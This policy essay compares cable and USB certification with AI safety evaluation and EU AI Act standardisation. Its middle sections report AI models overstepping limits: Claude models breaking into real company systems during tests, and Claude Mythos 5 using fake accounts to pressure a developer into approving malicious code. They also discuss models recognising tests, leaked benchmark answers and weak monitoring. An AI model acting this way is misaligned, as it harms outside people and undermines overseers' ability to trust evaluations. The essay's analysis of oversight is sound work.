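In early 2003 Fluke Networks introduced a much simpler tester for patch cords, and Quabbin said it was already "making the patch cord market honest". That claim was premature, because 85 per cent of the little-known makers' cords failed when tested seven years later. The tester made checking affordable, but buyers still had to use it or demand the results. The association found no sign that the makers of the failing cords had used an outside laboratory.

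When CCCA tested cables for fire safety in 2009 and 2012, it had a laboratory chemically analyse the materials in each cable before burning the cable. The analysis reliably predicted the fire test result. It worked on samples as short as five feet, whereas a fire test needs much more cable and destroys it.

The certifier Intertek, which owns the ETL mark, adopted a similar check, set out in its *UL 444 / CSA C22.2 No. 214-08 Communications Cable*. From October 2013, it recorded how the plastics in each newly certified cable absorbed infrared light. Once a year, an inspector takes at least 12 inches of cable for each insulation material and compares it with the record. If the material has changed completely, the maker must stop production and may not use the ETL mark until Intertek has tested samples from two further production lots. The check costs about $300 per material. It should catch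 a maker that has switched plastics permanently, but probably not one that uses the right plastic only when an inspector is due.

UL's market checks led it to issue public notices naming two companies that sold cable made overseas, according to *Vertical Cable, CMB cited* (Pfeifle, 2010). From 1 October 2010, UL also required a holographic label on every box of communications cable it certified, and makers had to destroy their old labels, Cabling Installation & Maintenance reported in *UL requires holographic labels for communications cable*. The new labels are harder to copy, and each has a serial number.

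The labels have been more useful for tracing bad cable than for preventing it. UL Solutions' *UL Warns of Potentially Hazardous Communications Cables* (2025) describes riser cable that failed the flame test even though its box had a holographic label. The serial numbers let UL limit its warning to 100 boxes. Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *UL warns UTP cable is a potential fire hazard* describes unbranded plenum cable with the same label and the same problem. CCCA (2011) and, in the same year, UL acknowledged that non-compliant cable would remain a problem as long as using cheaper materials was very profitable.

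### One engineer's cable reviews

In 2015 the new USB-C connector created a similar problem for phones and laptops. Cables joining it to older USB chargers needed a particular resistor to signal how much current the device could draw. Some makers fitted the wrong resistor, which shoppers could not see, so a device could draw too much current and damage the charger.

Benson Leung, a Google engineer who had worked on its Chromebook Pixel laptop, began buying these cables from Amazon, testing them and posting the results as customer reviews. *Beware bad USB-C cables, Google engineer warns* (Newman, 2015) reported that he had named seven bad cables from six vendors by early November. One manufacturer apologised publicly, according to The Register's *'Dodgy Type-C USB cable fried my laptop!'* (2016).

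The worst cable, from Surjtech, came in February 2016. Android Police's *Google Engineer Benson Leung Finds A USB Type-C Cable* (2016) reproduces Leung's review of it. The power and ground wires were swapped, and the cable ruined his laptop and two test instruments as soon as he plugged it in. It soon disappeared from Amazon.

An official certification programme already existed. USB-IF (2016), the industry group that supports the USB standards, said that month that it had certified 70 USB-C cables, and urged makers to submit the rest. But makers could sell cables without certification. *Amazon Wants To Protect You From Dangerous USB-C Cables* (Meyer, 2016) reported that at the end of March, Amazon banned USB-C cables that did not comply with the group's specifications. The rule did not require certification, so somebody still had to find the bad cables. Leung welcomed the ban and asked people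 to keep reporting them.

Leung picked the cables he reviewed himself, so we can't tell from his reviews what share of the cables on the market were bad. His reviews were effective because he named the products and published his findings where shoppers would see them before buying. CCCA tested far more products over four years, but buyers never learned which brands had failed.

### Certifying a model that changes

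A certificate based on tests of an AI model before release would cover only the version tested, like the one-off laboratory test in ISO/IEC's guide. The developer may later retrain the model, rewrite the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, connect it to new tools or loosen the filter that blocks dangerous requests. Any of these can change what the system does while its name stays the same. Berriche and colleagues found that changing only the software around a model can greatly change its results on cybersecurity benchmarks.

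AI is easier to certify than cable in one respect, because exact copies of a model do not vary as cables from a production line do. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, can show whether a model or its settings have changed at all, so it would be a much more exact fingerprint than Intertek's. But customers who use a model over the internet cannot compute the hash, so an auditor would need access to the developer's servers. A changed hash also does not show whether the change affects safety.

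Certifiers could also sample the market by testing the system through an ordinary customer account without the developer's knowledge. If they found a fault in a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer could fix it for everyone at once. A model that people have downloaded is more like cable installed above a ceiling, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

A certifier would have to decide in advance which changes require a new test. Intertek requires a maker to keep using the same insulation until Intertek has approved a new one. An AI scheme could require retesting after further training, new tools or weaker safeguards, but let the developer change the look of the website without retesting. It would also need to audit how the developer records such changes. European Accreditation's *Evidence before certification decision* (2020) applies the same principle to physical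 products. Under ISO/IEC's fullest type of product scheme, the certifier cannot issue a certificate on a test report alone and must also examine at least part of the production process or the management system.

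## How AI safety evaluation differs from interoperability testing

Fire tests for cable are a closer precedent for AI safety evaluation than interoperability tests for modems and Wi-Fi cards. Buyers wanted modems that worked with other companies' equipment, so makers had good reason to pass, and a modem that could not connect was soon obvious. Buyers get no such benefit from flame-retardant plastic or from a model's refusal to help somebody build a weapon, and they can't see when either is missing. Unlike cable, a model can also learn the test questions and may recognise a test.

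### What a developer gains from a stricter test

Suppose a voluntary test costs a maker *k*. The product fails with probability *p*, which costs the maker *D* in delay and repairs, and a pass brings *b* in extra sales. The maker gains from taking the test only if

(1 − *p*)*b* > *k* + *pD*.

Some operators held off buying cable modems until they were certified, so *b* was large. It is probably small for a test of whether a model helps with weapons, because the customer is rarely the person who would be harmed. The formula also leaves out harm to outsiders. A stricter test raises *p*, which lowers the left side and raises the right, so a developer that helps write the test has a reason to prefer an easy one.

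Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that the companies that make and sell AI also play a key role in designing its evaluations, which they use both as marketing and as evidence about regulation. They argue that policymakers treat these evaluations as if they were standards, although no consensus process produced them. A developer can publish its own benchmark without a vote, whereas even Qualcomm had to win votes in a committee that included its rivals.

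Cable makers also had little to gain from fire tests, but people who bore the losses could insist on them. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity, and states and cities later wrote the electrical code into law. Trout and colleagues want insurers to do something similar for AI agents by considering which standards a customer has been audited against and possibly refusing to cover customers that meet none. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea.

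The insurance precedent is weaker for the largest AI risks. A fire in one building seldom affects an insurer's other customers, but Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models underlie more than 80 per cent of AI deployments, so one fault could produce claims from many customers at once. They expect the worst cases to need government backstops and other special arrangements. Governments would then bear much of the loss, giving them the same reason to demand tests that insurers had.

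### Failures that nobody notices

Users get no warning when security is broken, as WEP showed, and even the company that runs a model can miss its misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found one case from January 2026 only in August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did), had missed the set that contained it.

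Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is some evidence that the search worked, since a search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6 per cent of the time. But the staff already knew about those four when they designed the search.

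Rare behaviour is also easy to miss in the test itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

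If a model misbehaves with probability *r* in each run, the chance that *n* independent runs all look clean is

(1 − *r*)^*n*.

At a rate of 9 in 43, a tester who stopped after five runs would have seen no misbehaviour 31 per cent of the time. If the true rate were one in a thousand, all 43 runs would be free of misbehaviour 96 per cent of the time. To rule out a rate above *r* with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs about 3/*r* runs without misbehaviour, or 3,000 for a rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, a popular model could still misbehave thousands of times a day.

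Fire laboratories also test for hidden hazards, by burning a sample under harsh, fixed conditions. AISI's test was similarly harsh because it ran Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. A standard could specify such conditions, along with the number of runs behind any claimed rate and how long a developer must keep its transcripts. But a rate calculated from those runs is reliable only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

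### Leaked questions and models that recognise a test

Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include test questions and their answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* looks at HCAST, a collection of tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons. METR acknowledges that 64 of the tasks, about 34 per cent, have public solutions. It is unclear how many of these are among the 97 HCAST tasks in METR's benchmark. If METR picked the 97 without regard to leakage, about 33 of them would have public solutions.

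Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, so in a test for dangerous capabilities they lead to too much caution. Leaks are more dangerous in a test of behaviour, because the model may have learnt which answers the testers want. Testers can limit both problems by keeping questions private and replacing them regularly.

Test awareness is harder to deal with. Unlike a cable, a model may work out that it is being tested and behave better for that reason. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible reasons are better training and awareness of the test. More runs of the same test won't show which is right, because both explanations predict good behaviour there.

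METR (2026) had already raised this problem in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of its behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

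A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In the four break-ins, the Claude models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. If a tester convinces a model that nothing is at stake, the model may behave better or worse than it would for real customers.

For cable, the answer to staged inspections was to buy samples on the open market. The closest equivalent for AI is to study records of training and real use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model, shortly before release, is not enough, because some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when the developer's own staff use the model, and many depend on the company's controls as well as on the model. Apollo is an evaluation company seeking this kind of access, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the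 argument fits the January break-in, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

### Test content that cannot be published

To reach consensus, a standards committee has to circulate its draft. It could not circulate a biological test whose questions or answer key explained how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and the same is true of some cyberattack tasks.

Questions kept secret to prevent leakage can be published once testers stop using them, which lets outsiders check their quality. But a hazardous biology question may have to stay secret permanently. Developers also withhold information for commercial reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything about its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. According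 to METR, Anthropic described its redactions in METR's November assessment as aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

A committee can still standardise the procedure and keep the questions secret, as MLCommons does with the hidden prompts in its AILuminate benchmark. It could publish rules on who may write questions, how to measure human performance on them, how many a second laboratory must check, and when to replace them. Readers could then see how closely the laboratories agreed, even though the questions were hidden from them.

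Using secret test questions would still require trusting the people who hold them. If only one party held the questions, the test would be as hard to check as the CCCA's tests of unnamed cables. Sharing the questions among several government institutes would help, although every extra copy makes a leak more likely.

### No agreed unit for danger

Laboratories measure crosstalk in decibels, but "dangerous capability" has no agreed unit. METR's time horizon looks like one because it is expressed in hours, but one of its main authors warned in January 2026 that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026). People also often mistake it for the length of time a model can work by itself.

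An evaluation can also run out of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities without more of them. Scores vary with the tester's prompts and software too, as the three institutes' joint exercise showed. And a high score may be misleading. Abdu and Jacobs note that passing the American bar exam, as GPT-4 did, is different from being able to do a lawyer's job.

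Without a settled measure, even a numerical threshold leaves room for argument. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

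A cable laboratory would check its instrument's error if a reading came that close to the limit. Anthropic and METR also had to judge which evidence to count.

Neither fire danger nor AI danger has a natural unit. The five-foot limit on flame spread in the plenum cable test is a convention, and a committee could adopt one for AI, such as the success rate on a defined kind of task with a fixed amount of effort by the tester. The committee would need evidence that the score tracked real harm, and it would have to keep adding harder tasks as AI systems improved. Cable makers may cheat on the plastic they use, but cable does not change so quickly that its test must be made harder every year.

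### Assessment by access and judgement

Outside evaluators can conclude so little from a test score that they increasingly read a company's documents and question its staff. METR's work on Anthropic moved in this direction during 2026. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information Anthropic supplied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then judged a written argument, without running any tests, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

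| METR's assessment | Subject | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | METR's own tests, including 38 hard software tasks |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, plus a few tests by METR |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) | Anthropic's internal risk report |
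| 5 November 2026 | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Extensive internal data, including the private risk report |

Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

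A pass mark would have hidden all of this. The reason for the conclusion matters most, because a conclusion that depends on limited capabilities stops holding as capabilities grow, and a certificate would not show that dependence.

The terms of the review were weak, though, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, although it did neither. On 15 October it announced better terms for future work. Six METR staff would get employee-like access, with company equipment and desks, and Anthropic would give up its veto but could still require narrow redactions. Anthropic compared these staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal powers, while METR has only an agreement with the company.

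OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will send six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

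Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

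Giving evaluators access does not make their judgements repeatable. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests also matter. METR admits that much of the redacted evidence in its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, so a different team with the same access might have reached a different view.

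Standards bodies could set common terms for this work, even if they can't standardise the judgement it requires. They could require every assessor to state what it saw, who paid, whether the company could veto or edit the text, and what the company removed. Developers already have their own rules on some of these points. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Common terms would also suit regular assessments of a whole company, which METR (2026) finds more promising than assessing one model at each release.

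### Whether to write standards now

NIST warned in 2024 that a standard written before the science is ready could do more harm than good. Abdu and Jacobs cite a 2025 article by Weidinger, Raji, Wallach and others, which found current benchmarks "not well suited" to understanding how AI systems perform in the real world. A committee that adopted one of those benchmarks could make it hard to replace. Developers would train their models to do well on it, laws and contracts would refer to it, and testers would have less reason to look for something better. Certified products similarly made the core of the 802.11n draft expensive to change.

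Trout and colleagues argue for starting now. Insurers usually offer limited cover for a new technology and expand it as claims data accumulate, but AI changes so fast that the data would always be out of date. Trout and colleagues propose frequent audits against standards that change as people learn from incidents. NTIA's complaint about the shortage of consensus standards also supports starting now.

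The networking record also supports this side because it shows that standards work can produce the science it needs. The Category 6 committee developed its way of measuring a plug because it had a limit to enforce, and it found faults by comparing laboratories' results. The three AI safety institutes found the source of their disagreement over mathematics scores only after agreeing to run the same test and share their code. If every laboratory reports different things, nobody can tell whether two results differ because of the models or the methods.

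The two sides disagree less than they seem to. NIST's warning applied more to fixed datasets than to testing methods, and Trout and colleagues want standards that people keep revising. Committees could resolve much of the disagreement by starting with reporting rules and measurement procedures and leaving test questions and pass thresholds for later.

Abdu and Jacobs' objection applies even to that modest start, because the word "standard" carries authority. A developer could follow a reporting rule, publish alarming results and still advertise compliance, much as cable vendors did with an incomplete draft of Category 6. An expiry date would limit the damage. IEEE's three-year limit for trial-use standards seems reasonable for a reporting format but far too long for a fixed set of tasks.

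## The EU AI Act: harmonised standards and the code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, relies on technical standards that were unfinished at the time. Its most detailed rules cover high-risk AI systems, which are used in fields such as recruitment, education and migration, or built into products with their own safety laws. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to supply the technical detail for these rules. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, and a group of independent experts wrote a code of practice for those models.

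The experts finished the code of practice in a little over nine months. The standards committee started work in June 2021, and its first standard gained legal force in October 2026, two months after most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

### How a harmonised standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards. The Commission can request these standards from three private organisations: CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation), CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology) and ETSI (which covers telecommunications). The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies.

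In February 2026 the European Commission set out the procedure in a reply to a complaint about the AI standards. The Commission specifies in a request which legal requirements the standards must cover, and a committee drafts the text. The national bodies then open the draft to public comment and vote on it, a stage called the enquiry. A second ballot, the formal vote, normally follows. Finally, the Commission checks the finished standard against the law and the request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard has legal effect only after this citation.

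A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's guidance on AI standards, this shifts the burden of proving non-compliance to the authorities. Companies may ignore the standard, but they must then demonstrate compliance some other way. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

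The EU's Court of Justice treats cited standards as part of EU law, although private organisations write them. In 2024 it ruled that an overriding public interest justified giving people access to these standards. The Commission argues that drafts and committee minutes are different because they have no legal effect.

The Commission makes its final check of a standard using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The standard's wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible and show compliance in a way that can be objectively verified. The Category 6 cable committee needed many rounds of interlaboratory testing to come close to meeting these requirements for a plug.

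### From the 2023 request to the missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a new joint committee, JTC 21, which has drawn participants from more than 20 countries. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards by April 2025 in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
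| May 2023 | Commission's first request, due April 2025 |
| July 2024 | AI Act published |
| February 2025 | Commission reviews all the drafts |
| June 2025 | Commission replaces its request |
| October 2025 | First draft goes to enquiry; CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
| June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve the first standard |
| October 2026 | Commission cites it in the Official Journal |

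JTC 21 missed the April deadline, and sources disagree about the next one. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, says that the revised request extended the deadline to August 2025 and that the committee missed this date too. Slides by the committee's secretariat, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give August 2026. The difference hardly matters for judging JTC 21's pace, because the committee expected its first mature drafts only in the last quarter of 2025, after the earlier date, and had finished only one standard by the later one.

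### Why the standards were late

In its slides, the secretariat blames the difficulty of the subject, the time needed for consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had also complained that newcomers reopened nearly settled questions.

The legal timetable also made the deadline harder to meet. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act when the Commission made its first request. They published the final text 14 months later, which left JTC 21 less than ten months to fit its drafts to the law. The revised request, which matched the final Act, arrived in June 2025, after the original deadline had passed, so no committee could have met that deadline.

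The Commission also discovered basic problems late. In February 2025, two months before the drafts were due, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them. The Commission says the main problems were the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. A committee would normally settle these near the start of a project.

JTC 21 also could not save much time by copying existing work. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, had been available since 2023, but the Commission ruled that it was unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement because the two have different purposes and define risk differently. ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The Act addresses harm to other people's health, safety and rights, so a company could manage risk well in ISO's sense and still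 endanger the public.

Standards work also depends heavily on time donated by experts or their employers. A large company can assign staff to it for years, but a charity or small firm often cannot. The Commission's evaluation of the standards system found that long procedures and the cost of taking part were among the main obstacles for groups representing consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. The EU pays these groups to participate. On average, the consumer group ANEC receives €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but this money must cover all subjects, not just AI. StandICT, an EU-funded programme for individual experts, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 people, or roughly €7,800 each.

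Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, says a few large companies dominate AI standardisation. If true, that could weaken the standards, but it less obviously explains the delay. Simcoe's research on the IETF found that conflict between commercial interests slowed committees down. A single company with enough votes can push a text through quickly, as Qualcomm's rivals feared it would in 802.20.

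Companies could still have slowed the work because they preferred no standard. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a participant that loses nothing by waiting has no reason to give way. Makers of high-risk systems may have had a reason to wait once politicians began discussing whether to postpone the rules because the standards were late. There is no public evidence that any company stalled for this reason. Simcoe could test for commercial conflict in the IETF because it publishes its drafts and emails, but outsiders cannot run the same test on JTC 21 because it keeps its working documents private.

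The legal explanation fits the dates best but accounts for only part of the delay. Four months after JTC 21 received the revised request, CEN and CENELEC still considered six of its drafts so late that they changed the procedure.

### The shortcut of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met on 14–16 October 2025 and adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish the six most delayed drafts. The larger working groups would receive each text "for information and final comments" before the enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, there would be no formal vote. JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start immediately after publication, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision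 to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

People who had argued over these drafts for years would lose control of the wording just before it became final. They could comment, but the small group would decide how to respond. CEN and CENELEC said they had consulted the groups representing consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. The enquiry is a safeguard because the national bodies can still reject a draft.

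Putting off the comments is harder to defend. ISO's rules also let a committee skip the final vote after a successful enquiry, but normally only if it makes no technical changes. If a reviewer found a serious error in a draft that most countries supported, the European shortcut would leave the error in the published text until the next version. A country that noticed it would have to either vote against a standard that companies urgently needed or accept one with a known fault.

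The networking cases support both choices. The cable operators left good voice support out of the first version of DOCSIS, and their customers benefited from having modems sooner. But they left out that feature knowingly, whereas a mistake in WEP's encryption exposed users for years. Companies that have built their compliance systems around a first version will also have a reason to oppose large changes to the second, as the sellers of draft 802.11n products did.

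The Commission can refuse to cite a faulty standard, which limits the danger, but a refusal would send the text back and lose much of the time saved. No standard that skipped the formal vote had gained legal force by late October 2026, so it is too early to judge the shortcut by its results. The first standard appears to have taken the ordinary route, since its stage record in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows a formal approval vote closing on 11 June 2026.

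### The first standard and what it requires

That first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. The draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went to enquiry in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC approved the final text eight months later and had published it by the end of July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service listed it as the only harmonised standard for the Act. All the others were still in development about ten weeks before the end-of-year target.

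CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. It covers how to set up and maintain a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to control its work. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the standard is meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act. Article 17 requires providers to have written procedures for testing a system before, during and after development, and to state how often they will test, but it does not specify which tests to run or what score is good enough.

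EN 18286 mainly sets rules for the organisation. Such rules go out of date slowly, but they cannot ensure that two companies' test results are comparable. A company might follow its procedures perfectly and still use a poor test.

The standards on accuracy, robustness and risk management should say more about testing, but they have no final text. For now, companies have to work from the Act itself, which sets these general duties:

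| Subject | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Testing before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance and suited to the system's purpose | Which metrics and thresholds |
| Accuracy | An appropriate level of accuracy, with the levels and metrics stated in the instructions for use | What level is appropriate, and how to measure it |
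| Robustness | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | How many faults to test, and how severe they should be |

A general standard could hardly set one accuracy threshold for systems as different as a program that ranks job applicants and one that checks identity at a border, because they make different mistakes with different consequences. The committee could more usefully specify how to choose a metric, how many cases to test, and how to report uncertainty. It could borrow from ISO's testing documents where they fit the law, since an agreement with ISO allows CEN to adopt international standards.

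The Commission's checklist will push the drafters towards such detail, because it calls for requirements on the product's design and properties rather than on the maker's competence or resources. A standard that only required companies to have a suitable process would satisfy Article 17 but would probably be too vague for accuracy or robustness.

### The postponement of the high-risk rules

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. By late 2025 it was clear that companies would not have the standards in time, and the Commission proposed amending the Act so that the rules would start once standards and other support were available, or on fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states dropped the link to standards and support and kept fixed dates, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

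The amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules would have applied. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education and biometrics, must comply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Systems built into regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

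The regulation's introduction gives late standards as one reason for the change. It also mentions member states' delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment, so drafting the standards faster would not have put everything in place (European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)).

Fixed dates are the better choice if companies help to write the standards. If the rules had taken effect only when the standards were ready, every month of argument in JTC 21 could have given providers another month without obligations. With a fixed date, a provider that delays the standard risks having to comply without a presumption of conformity. That incentive is weaker now that Parliament and the member states have moved the date once, because companies may expect them to move it again.

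The new timetable is also fairly tight. The Commission cited EN 18286 about four months after its approval. If CEN and CENELEC approved the remaining standards at the end of 2026 and the Commission again took about four months, it would cite them around the end of April 2027. Providers of stand-alone systems would then have about seven months to adapt.

If no satisfactory standard is available, the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so at that stage, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

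### The complaint about undisclosed affiliations

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21 and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. In July, while that request was still open, the Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It called for affiliations, minutes and working documents to be published, and for consultants to name the clients they represented. In late August the Commission replied to the May request that it held no documents showing affiliations and did not directly receive the agendas or minutes. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK in September.

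The European Commission's reply shows that even the regulator had limited information about the committee's members. Five officials from the unit that supervises the Act, and a few colleagues, had access to the committee's online platform. The membership list there gave only the national body that had appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about one another's identity or affiliation.

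The Commission disputed the claim that industry dominated the committee. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But the Commission's reply omits the number of respondents, and the results are on the closed platform. The "independents" could also include consultants who work for a large company, as some did in 802.20, and JTC 21 has no public list that would identify them.

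The Commission argues that the rules for its own expert groups would not suit standards work, because members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. This would exclude the AI companies whose technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason to let people with a commercial interest take part, but they could still be required to disclose it. IEEE 802.20 kept its company engineers and made them name their sponsors. The Commission's only comment on publishing the committee's composition was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Publishing the drafts might reduce sales of standards, but a list of employers seems unlikely to.

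The Commission also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In April 2026 Anjinho wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that important issues remained. The Court had ruled on access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting to find out what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

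Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and gave the standards a meaningful review. But Anjinho stressed the importance of transparency for rules that would play a key part in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome two days later. The Commission does not have to follow the suggestions. A review of the finished text cannot replace disclosure, because a test that the drafters left out is much harder to notice than one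 they included.

### A code written by independent chairs

For general-purpose models, the Act provided a quicker route. It required the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to have a code of practice ready by 2 May 2025. The AI Office opened the work to companies, academics, civil society and others, and about 1,000 participants joined. It appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly researchers, to lead four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk.

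The first plenary took place on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and participants responded to each in writing and at meetings. The chairs decided which comments to accept, and nobody voted on the text. The final version was published on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline but three weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The Commission and the member states endorsed it at the start of August.

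| | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Request of May 2023 | Plenary of September 2024 |
| First final text | July 2026 (38 months) | July 2025 (just over 9 months) |
| Who settles the text | National bodies, by vote | Independent chairs |
| Effect | Presumption of conformity once cited | Recognised way to show compliance, without the presumption |

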